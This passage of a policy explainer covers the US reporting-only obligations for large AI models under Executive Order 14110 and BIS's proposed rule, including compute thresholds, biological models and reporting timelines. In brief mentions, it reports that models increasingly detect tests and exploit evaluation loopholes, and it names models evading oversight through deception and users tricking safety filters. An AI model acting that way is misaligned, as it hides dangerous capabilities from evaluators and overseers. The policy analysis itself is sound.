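# Reporting-only obligations for dual-use foundation models in United States policy

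## What is a reporting-only obligation for an AI model?

A reporting-only obligation is a legal duty to give the government specified information, with no duty to pass a test or obtain permission. In United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI), the term describes the federal approach to the largest AI models between October 2023 and January 2025. President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to find out what the developers of those models were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. Developers could choose their own tests and release a model without approval.

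The duty came from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. This one covers subjects from hiring to health care, and the reporting duties take up part of section 4.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, ran the reporting scheme.

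### Models, weights, compute and red teams

A foundation model is an AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising text or writing computer code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish the model from the system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The duties in E.O. 14110 applied to models.

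Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The term "parameters" covers all the numbers a model learns, including weights.

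Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief who copies the weights gets the system for almost nothing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an online service.

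Training happens in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run enormous amounts of general data through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. BIS included both stages in its definition of a training run when it proposed quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters, in the Federal Register (2024). (That proposal is "the proposed rule" from here on.)

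Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers stored in floating-point form, a computer's version of scientific notation. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, an industry convention that BIS wrote into the proposed rule.

Total FLOP, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the amount that triggered a report under E.O. 14110.

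Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws and dangerous capabilities. Testers act as adversaries, for example by trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon or by looking for ways around its filters. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule one out, since another tester might have succeeded. The value of a clean red-team result in a company's report therefore depends on the quality of the testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

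### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" is an old term in arms control and export law for goods with both peaceful and harmful uses. Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, applies it to a model that meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data. A model that had learned only from chest X-rays would fall outside.
- It generally uses self-supervision. The model learns by predicting missing parts of its own data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label each example by hand.
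- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters. The order gives no exact figure.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. A model that someone could easily modify to perform at that level also qualifies.

The order then gives three examples of such risks. They follow the words "such as", so the list is open.

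One example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether the help is substantial depends on what non-experts could do without the model, and the evidence is disputed. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that language models added much. They examined a widely reported student exercise in which chatbots had suggested pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them, and found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Bengio and colleagues, however, report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

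Another example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks against a wide range of targets by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The last example is a model that can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. This danger comes from the model's own behaviour, whereas the weapons and cyber examples mainly concern people misusing a model.

The order's definition explicitly covers models with technical safeguards meant to keep users from reaching the unsafe capabilities. This makes sense because a filter that blocks dangerous questions is often separate software around the model, and the ability stays in the weights. A user who tricks the filter can reach that ability, and so can a thief who runs the weights without it. Without this provision, a developer could have argued that adding a filter ended its duty to report.

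The fifth condition is hard to apply in advance because it depends on what a model can do, which a company still planning the model cannot know. The order therefore covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models, and it used computing power as the working threshold for reports.

### Four degrees of obligation

Governments can ask more or less of an AI developer. The table sets out four degrees, from the lightest to the heaviest.

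| Degree | Who produces the information? | Who checks it? | Can anyone say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, if it chooses to | Nobody, unless the developer invites a check | Only the developer itself |
| Reporting-only obligation | The developer, because the law requires it | Officials, who read the report and may ask questions | No. Officials can send back an incomplete report, but they cannot block the model |
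| Testing requirement | Whoever runs the evaluation: the developer, an outside body or the government | The evaluator, or an agency that reviews the results | Only if the law attaches a consequence to a bad result |
| Licensing requirement | The applicant, sometimes with an inspection on top | The licensing authority | Yes. The authority can refuse permission to train or release |

Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

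New York City's rule on automated hiring tools is an example of a duty to test. It requires bias audits and makes employers, rather than the tools' developers, responsible for them. Licensing is the heaviest obligation, and vaccines are an example. The manufacturer submits its studies, production details and a draft label to the Food and Drug Administration, then waits for a review that may include an inspection. It cannot legally sell the vaccine until the agency approves it.

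The description of the reporting-only obligation as the lightest tier of regulation is an analyst's. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper in favour of a government register of AI models, supports a similar ranking. It argues that licensing and mandatory standards demand more resources from both regulators and companies than a register does. It also argues that a register should be a standalone tool, because safety evaluations and laboratory security practices are too immature for a government to enforce with confidence. The argument therefore depends on timing as much as on the burden of regulation, and it weakens as testing methods improve.

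E.O. 14110 itself did not set up escalating tiers of obligations. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require "information, reports, or records", but did not make reporting a first step towards a licence. Elsewhere, the order called for robust evaluations as a matter of policy and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, to write guidelines for red-team testing. Those guidelines were meant to help developers test their models, not to require testing.

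The degrees can overlap. Guha and colleagues point out that a duty to report how fairly a model treats particular groups works as an internal audit, because the developer has to measure fairness first. An expensive enough reporting duty can even act as a ban on smaller firms. A law that requires a company to report the results of a named test in effect requires it to run that test. If the law covers only whatever tests the company has run, a company that has run none has nothing to report. E.O. 14110 used this weaker wording until the federal guidelines were ready, requiring companies to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in certain areas of danger.

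### Confidential reports and publication

People in AI policy often use "disclosure" whether a company publishes information or gives it to the government in confidence. Guha and colleagues use "disclosure" only for informing the public and call informing the government "registration". The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025 was closer to registration, though many registration proposals would ban the use of unreported models and the order did not.

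BIS treated the information companies submitted as confidential. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, relies on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the statute under which BIS demanded the information. Section 705 prohibits publishing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

There are good reasons to keep these reports secret. A useful report on how a company guards its model weights would also help a thief steal them, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone exploit it. Companies also worry about competitors. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that businesses now make heavy use of the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records, to learn about one another. Companies also have less reason to omit embarrassing details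 if they expect their reports to stay secret.

The drawback of confidential reporting is that only officials can act on the reports. Customers cannot compare two developers' test results, outside researchers cannot point out that a test was badly designed, and the public cannot tell whether an agency acted on a worrying report. This is why Guha and colleagues find the benefit of registration clearest when it informs a government decision. If officials have no decision to make, a confidential report may have very little effect.

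Publishing a claim does not guarantee that anyone will check it either. American food companies print nutrition facts on their packages, but few shoppers can test their accuracy. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry. Published claims about an AI model can also go unchecked if outsiders lack access to the model or the skill to test it.

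Some laws combine reporting to the government with disclosure to the public. People who act as agents of foreign governments in the United States must register with the Justice Department and file copies of the material they distribute, which the public can inspect. The federal AI scheme had no such public file.

### The main dates

Biden signed E.O. 14110 on 30 October 2023. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024, it published the proposed rule, which would have replaced that single survey with quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the policy archive AGORA now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

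## Which models and computing clusters had to be reported, and was computing power a good trigger?

E.O. 14110 used computing power to decide who had to report. Section 4.2(b), in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reportable models and clusters, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, three thresholds applied:

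- A model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A model whose training used "primarily biological sequence data" and more than 10^23 operations. Such data record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins as long strings of letters.
- A computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Its machines had to stand in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between them.

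The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The concern behind it appears in Section 4.4 of the order, which commissions a study of how AI models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks.

In the proposed rule, BIS kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but changed most of the conditions attached to them. It left the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to a separate survey.

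| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
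| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |

The networking condition separates a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of ordinary servers. During training the chips constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. Networks for Nvidia's H100 chip commonly give each chip a 400 Gbit/s link, and those for the older A100 chip 200 Gbit/s, so raising the minimum speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have excluded many older clusters. Dropping the location condition would have brought more clusters in. Under the order, a company could have stayed below the threshold by spreading its machines over two sites, but the proposed rule would have counted them as one cluster if the link between the sites was fast enough.

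The phrase "without sparsity" specifies which chip speed to use. Chipmakers often advertise the speed a chip would reach if it could skip half of its multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Skipping them doubles the speed, but ordinary training runs rarely benefit. BIS chose the lower figure, so fewer clusters qualified.

The order also applied its thresholds to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's speed, networking and location conditions, so a smaller model trained on an enormous cluster would not be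 reported.

### Counting the operations

Whole-number and floating-point operations count equally, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching between them. Neither text distinguishes between number formats, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 16-bit numbers does, even though it is less work for a chip.

The proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, although chips perform the pair in a single step. If BIS had counted the pair as one operation, developers could have used about twice as much computation to train a model before having to report it.

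A standard approximation turns the threshold into the size of a model. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

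Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those.

The formula covers only pre-training, but BIS also counted post-training. The agency's examples include fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

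The order and the proposed rule differ on whether to add together the computing used in separate stages of training. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^24 to fine-tune it. Under the order, the result is arguably a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whoever performed them. Under the proposed rule, the test is whether the company itself conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and it did not. This test avoids many reports about variants of one model, but it would not cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model to give it a dangerous skill.

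BIS was also inconsistent about which models it meant. Its request for comments in the Federal Register refers to training runs for dual-use foundation models, but the regulatory text covers "any AI model training run" above the threshold, which, read literally, includes a very large weather model.

### How large a threshold cluster is

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about 12 days. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another, and parts fail. At 40% utilisation, the same run takes 29 days. The cluster threshold covered hardware that could produce a reportable model in about a month. Owners had to report this hardware even if they didn't plan to train such a model.

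The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on the arithmetic format used to measure their speed, so the same cluster could be above or below it. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit. A cluster would therefore need roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold by the 16-bit figure and 50,000 by the 8-bit figure. The newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 and 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in those formats, which lowers the numbers to about 44,000 and 22,000. Using its 4-bit mode would lower the number to about 11,000.

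For the largest operators, that ambiguity no longer matters. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100s. Epoch's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* bases such comparisons on 8-bit speed. By that measure, Colossus 2 performs about 3 × 10^21 operations per second, thirty times the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 23 hours.

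### The models above 10^26

Few developers publish their training compute, so public counts rely on outside estimates. Where possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, or from the chips used and training time. Otherwise it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. The table gives its figures for some of the largest models. The Grok 4 figure comes from a separate Epoch AI summary, which in 2026 still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

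| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

The estimates are rough. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" figure is accurate within a factor of three, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty. Grok-3's training compute, which Epoch rates as a high-precision figure, would exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations even if the estimate were three times too high. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is less certain. Epoch thinks training it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that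 includes the threshold.

Epoch's detailed list ends in mid-2025, so the current number of models above the threshold can only be estimated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest training runs of 2026 went well past 10^27, and Epoch's record is out of date because developers have not disclosed them. Mandatory reports would have provided an actual count.

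When BIS published the proposed rule, it said the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. The same analysis projected that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. In Epoch's later data, the first model to do so is Grok-3, which xAI released on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order on 20 January. An earlier model may have passed 10^26, because Epoch has no figure for several models released in December 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 2, and judges only that they probably exceeded 10^25.

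No released model is known to have crossed the threshold while the order stood. But the order also covered training in progress, and Grok-3's training run probably passed 10^26 operations before the revocation on 20 January. If the run had only just reached 10^26 that day, xAI would have had to complete the other 3.6 × 10^26 operations in the 28 days before release. At 40% utilisation, that would have taken a cluster almost four times the order's reporting threshold for clusters, and left no time to test the model.

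### Biological models crossed their threshold first

Biological sequence models had passed the threshold of 10^23 operations before the order existed. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein sequence model, at about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. The formula gives the same figure for its 100 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, trained it in the first half of 2023, and an American reporting duty was very unlikely to reach them. More than a dozen other models came within a factor of ten of the threshold.

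An American model crossed the biological threshold while the order was in force. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up led by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3, which generates new proteins to a user's specification (Fortune, 2024). The announcement, now published as Biohub's *ESM3*, reports that the model has 98 billion parameters and used more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the threshold. It was still arguable whether the threshold applied, because the order mentions only sequence data and ESM3 also learned from the three-dimensional structure and function of proteins.

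Evo 2, a model of DNA, was released in February 2025 (AIwire, *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species*, 2025), a month after the reporting requirement ended. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold and about a fiftieth of the general one. The team published the weights, the code and the training data.

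These models fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model badly. A protein model is hardly trained on "broad data", and its uses are mostly in biology, not "across a wide range of contexts". Under Section 4.2(b), however, the Commerce Secretary had to require reports for any model above the biological threshold. A developer could have relied on either passage to decide whether it had to report, which may be one reason a separate survey made sense.

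The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Galactica-120B, a language model trained mostly on text but partly on biological databases, took more than 10^23 operations to train. Epoch concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply to it because biology made up a minority of its data. Epoch estimated that a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a general model on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not have to report it, because the sequences would be a small part of the training data. That model might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller, purely biological model that did have to be reported.

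### Why regulators count computing power

Before training starts, a developer knows how much compute it will use but not what the finished model will be able to do. It has to reserve the chips and find the money months ahead, so it can say whether a planned run will exceed 10^26 operations.

Training compute is also hard to misreport, because an official can calculate it from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and the two results should roughly agree. An agency could check a report on a cluster against satellite images and building permits, which Epoch uses to track AI data centres.

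A high threshold spares small firms. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch, and 10^26 costs considerably more. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model would fall far below the threshold.

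Among language models of similar age, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. When Epoch's researchers hid the known training compute of several models and estimated it from test scores, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They had to leave out older, less efficient models to get this result, which points to the main weakness of a fixed threshold: as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can do more.

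### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026, and a developer could build it without reporting. Companies at the frontier stay above the threshold because they use these efficiency gains to train stronger models, but a fixed threshold misses developers who reach the same abilities a few years later.

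Over time, a fixed computing threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch suggested in April 2024 that thresholds might need to rise to stay focused on cutting-edge models. Raising the threshold would keep the list short but leave out more of the capable models. Lowering it would include those models, along with dozens of harmless ones. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to update the conditions regularly, but updates help only if officials know whether they would rather miss capable models or include harmless ones.

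Distillation makes computing power an even less reliable trigger. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. BIS's definition of training covers a model learning from data but doesn't mention the computing power that another model used to produce the data. If one company trains both models, it has already reported the large one. The problem arises when a second company distils a rival's model and has never trained anything near 10^26 operations itself.

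The two texts also left out the computing power used to run a model after training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computing at that stage produces better answers. The best scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason would count under the proposed rule, but the computing power that customers then use to run it would not. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities.

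Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Developers who can gain more from better post-training than from a larger pre-training run have less reason to approach a compute threshold.

The most important objection for public safety is that compute is only loosely related to danger. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which have little to do with the weapons and cyberattacks that the order named. The connection is even weaker in biology. A later Epoch AI survey covered 1,196 biological models, and those whose developers reported training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. Its researchers judged that the supply and quality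 of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

Evo 2 supports their view. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. Brixi and colleagues then found that the model was poor at predicting such sequences and that its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the computing power set as the biological threshold, but it was weak in the area that most worries biosecurity experts. A much smaller model trained on the missing viruses might be more useful to an attacker and not have to be reported.

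The cluster threshold didn't help identify biological models either. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips, which have a few hundred times less capacity than a reportable cluster. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^23 operations, the reporting threshold for biological models, in about three days.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Under a reporting-only obligation, a company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only has to answer questions, so a rough filter is tolerable. If the same threshold triggered a licensing requirement, every harmless model above it would have to wait for a permit. Missing a dangerous model is serious in either case, and compute performs worst at avoiding that error.

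### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risks", but its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models that probably exceeded the European threshold and could not rule out another 22. Only Grok-3 was clearly above the American threshold. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B fall between the two.

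The European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers models sooner, but it also becomes less selective sooner. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above it. The Union must also decide how to treat modified models. Discussions that Epoch cites suggested that a fine-tuned model would not count separately unless the changes significantly altered its risk, which is a sensible answer to a question the American texts left open. American lawmakers have kept the higher threshold of 10^26, which California's SB 53 also uses.

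### Company size, spending and measured ability

A government could instead make every developer above a certain revenue or research budget report on all its important models. This would cover distilled and reasoning models without anyone counting operations, and a company would still have to report if it adopted a more efficient training method. Accountants already measure revenue and spending, although a company could try to move either to a subsidiary.

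A developer's size, however, does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. A large retailer could spend heavily on harmless recommendation software, while a small laboratory could produce a dangerous model. In biology, EvolutionaryScale had just raised $142 million when it announced ESM3, a small sum compared with the budgets of the largest AI companies. The Arc Institute, a research institute, led the work on Evo 2 with university and industry partners. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models in Epoch's survey. A revenue threshold would miss them, whereas BIS had defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centres.

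A trigger based on measured ability comes closest to the real concern. A rule could require a report when a model passes a test of, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and a 2026 federal order uses a cyber benchmark in this way. Such a trigger applies however the model acquired its skill. But the test result arrives only after training, when a thief could already steal the weights, so it cannot support a duty to report plans. The trigger also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, or to avoid drawing out the model's full ability, because a low score means no report. Someone would also have to specify the test and replace it as models become too capable for it.

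A trigger based on capabilities would often lack test results for biological models. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch's survey had any reported evaluation of dangerous capabilities before release, and most of those were general-purpose language models from the leading companies. The government would first have to require developers to test their models, and the scheme would then no longer be reporting-only.

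For biological models, training data might be a better trigger than computing power. A reporting rule could depend on whether a developer uses the genomes of dangerous viruses, which the developer knows before training starts. The results for Evo 2 suggest that this choice affects a model's abilities. But once the weights are public, someone else can fine-tune the model on the missing data and restore the ability, as Epoch's researchers warn. This would take far too little compute to reach any of the federal thresholds.

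## What did a company have to tell the government, and by when?

Under the rule BIS proposed in September 2024, a company above the computing thresholds would have emailed BIS a brief notice of its large training runs and computing clusters each quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 but never made the rule final.

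### Who had to send a notice

The duty fell on any "covered U.S. person", a term that includes American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, along with their foreign branches. An American company could not avoid the rule just by training its model in a data centre abroad. But a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a branch, so a company that trained a model through one might have argued that it owed no notice.

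A covered person had to notify BIS if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster above the speed and networking thresholds. It also had to notify BIS if it planned to do either within six months.

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to list the activities the company planned for the following six months, so a notice of 15 April would cover the period to 15 October. Because these periods overlapped, a training run planned well in advance would normally appear in two notices before it began.

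### A run planned for August

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company planned one large training run for August. The rule set deadlines only for companies, so the dates of BIS's actions in this example are assumptions.

| Step | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company sends its quarterly notice | Fixed date | 15 April 2025 |
| BIS sends questions | No limit | 1 May |
| Company answers | 30 calendar days | By 31 May |
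| BIS points out gaps in the answers | No limit | 10 June |
| Company sends a corrected version | 14 calendar days | By 24 June |
| BIS asks for clarification | No limit | 1 July |
| Company clarifies | 7 calendar days, or longer if BIS agrees | By 8 July |
| Company lists the August run again | Fixed date | 15 July |
| Company trains the model | None | 4 August to early September |
| Company reports the run as past activity | Fixed date | 15 October |
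| Company confirms each quarter that it has nothing to report | Seven quarters | 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 |

BIS could send back incomplete answers any number of times, and the company had another 14 days to reply each time. In this example, BIS has a full account of the company's plans and security about four weeks before training starts. If it had waited until 15 July to send its questions, the answers would have been due on 14 August, after the run began. Either way, BIS could not have stopped the run. The law firm Dorsey (2024) noted that the rule did not itself restrict any activity, although the information could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI work.

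After its last notice, a company had to file seven statements of "no applicable activities", which kept it in contact with BIS for almost two years. Without them, officials could not have told whether the company had stopped training large models or had only stopped reporting them. After the seventh statement, the company did not have to file anything until it had a new training run or cluster to report.

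BIS would have received test results much later than plans. The company in the example would have no model to test in May 2025, so BIS could obtain the results only after the October notice. If BIS sent questions on 1 November, the answers would be due on 1 December, and the company might have released the model by then. No deadline in the rule depended on the release date.

In *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth organisation Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before a release, and in the two weeks before or after a large training run began. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Employees disagreed about the reason. Encode Justice calculated that, on a quarterly schedule, BIS might not have heard of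 such an incident for two and a half months.

### A run between two notices

Now suppose the company has no plans on 15 April but decides on 20 April to train a large model. The run starts on 1 June and ends on 3 July. The company does not have to notify BIS until 15 July, twelve days after the run ends. If BIS sends its questions on 1 August, the answers are due on 31 August, about eight weeks after the run ends. This timing is realistic because a cluster at the reporting threshold takes about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

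It was unclear whether the July notice had to describe this run. The instructions in the regulatory text mention only activities planned for the next six months. BIS clearly intended companies to report what they had done during the quarter as well, but it said so only in the preamble, the explanation printed before the text, which is not binding.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, described this gap in its comment. It proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold should tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. It also worried that the fixed dates would give companies a reason to start risky runs just after a report.

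Other groups wanted fast reports of discoveries as well as of training runs. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements in capability with imminent consequences for national defence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked for reports of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week (Chaudhry 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a broader recommendation in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be allowed to request reports outside the schedule whenever a rapid breakthrough called for them.

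MIRI's proposal would be the easiest to enforce, because BIS could use budgets and chip reservations to check when a company decided to start a run. A "major" improvement or an "unforeseen" behaviour would be harder to check, because the company itself would judge whether one had occurred.

### What BIS would ask

The notice itself had no set form. The detail would come in the answers to BIS's questions, which had to address four subjects:

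- **Training activities.** What the company was doing or planning in order to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats, both physically and online.
- **Model weights.** Who owned and possessed the weights of such models, and how the company protected them.
- **Red-team results.** How the finished models had performed in relevant tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.
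- **Other safety or security information.** Anything else about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that concerned national security.

E.O. 14110 had already covered three of the reporting subjects: training activities, model weights and red-team results. BIS added the broad final subject on the list and wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects.

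This freedom had some limits, because BIS planned to add the rule to its general regulations on industry surveys. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the scheme as an extension of the agency's long-running surveys of defence industries. The regulations, which BIS reproduces on its website, bar the agency from sending a survey before it has defined the scope and purpose, and from asking for data if it can already get adequate data from another authoritative source. They also say that a company fails to comply if it gives only totals when BIS asked for specifics.

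Companies therefore faced penalties for not fully answering questions they could not see in advance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through an open consultation. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) asked for a narrower survey with more room for companies to explain, for instance, that some safeguards belong in an application rather than in the model. It also argued that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to declare a model fit or unfit for release, and that asking whether the right safeguards are in place often makes more sense than asking whether a company would "pause" development. These comments suggest that BIS had already asked about such matters in its January 2024 survey.

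Some supporters of the rule also wanted more certainty. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged BIS to specify in the final rule what information it required. Encode Justice, however, valued the agency's freedom to change its questions, because that flexibility would keep the rule from becoming obsolete within two or three generations of models. A fixed core of questions with a supplement that BIS could update would have largely met both concerns, although nobody could have written a complete list for technology that changes this fast.

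Palisade Research suggested that companies should also forecast when they or others might build models with particular dangerous capabilities, and fill in a short summary form that non-experts could understand. The form seems especially useful because officials outside BIS would otherwise need a specialist to tell them whether a table of test scores was alarming.

### Who received questions that did not fit

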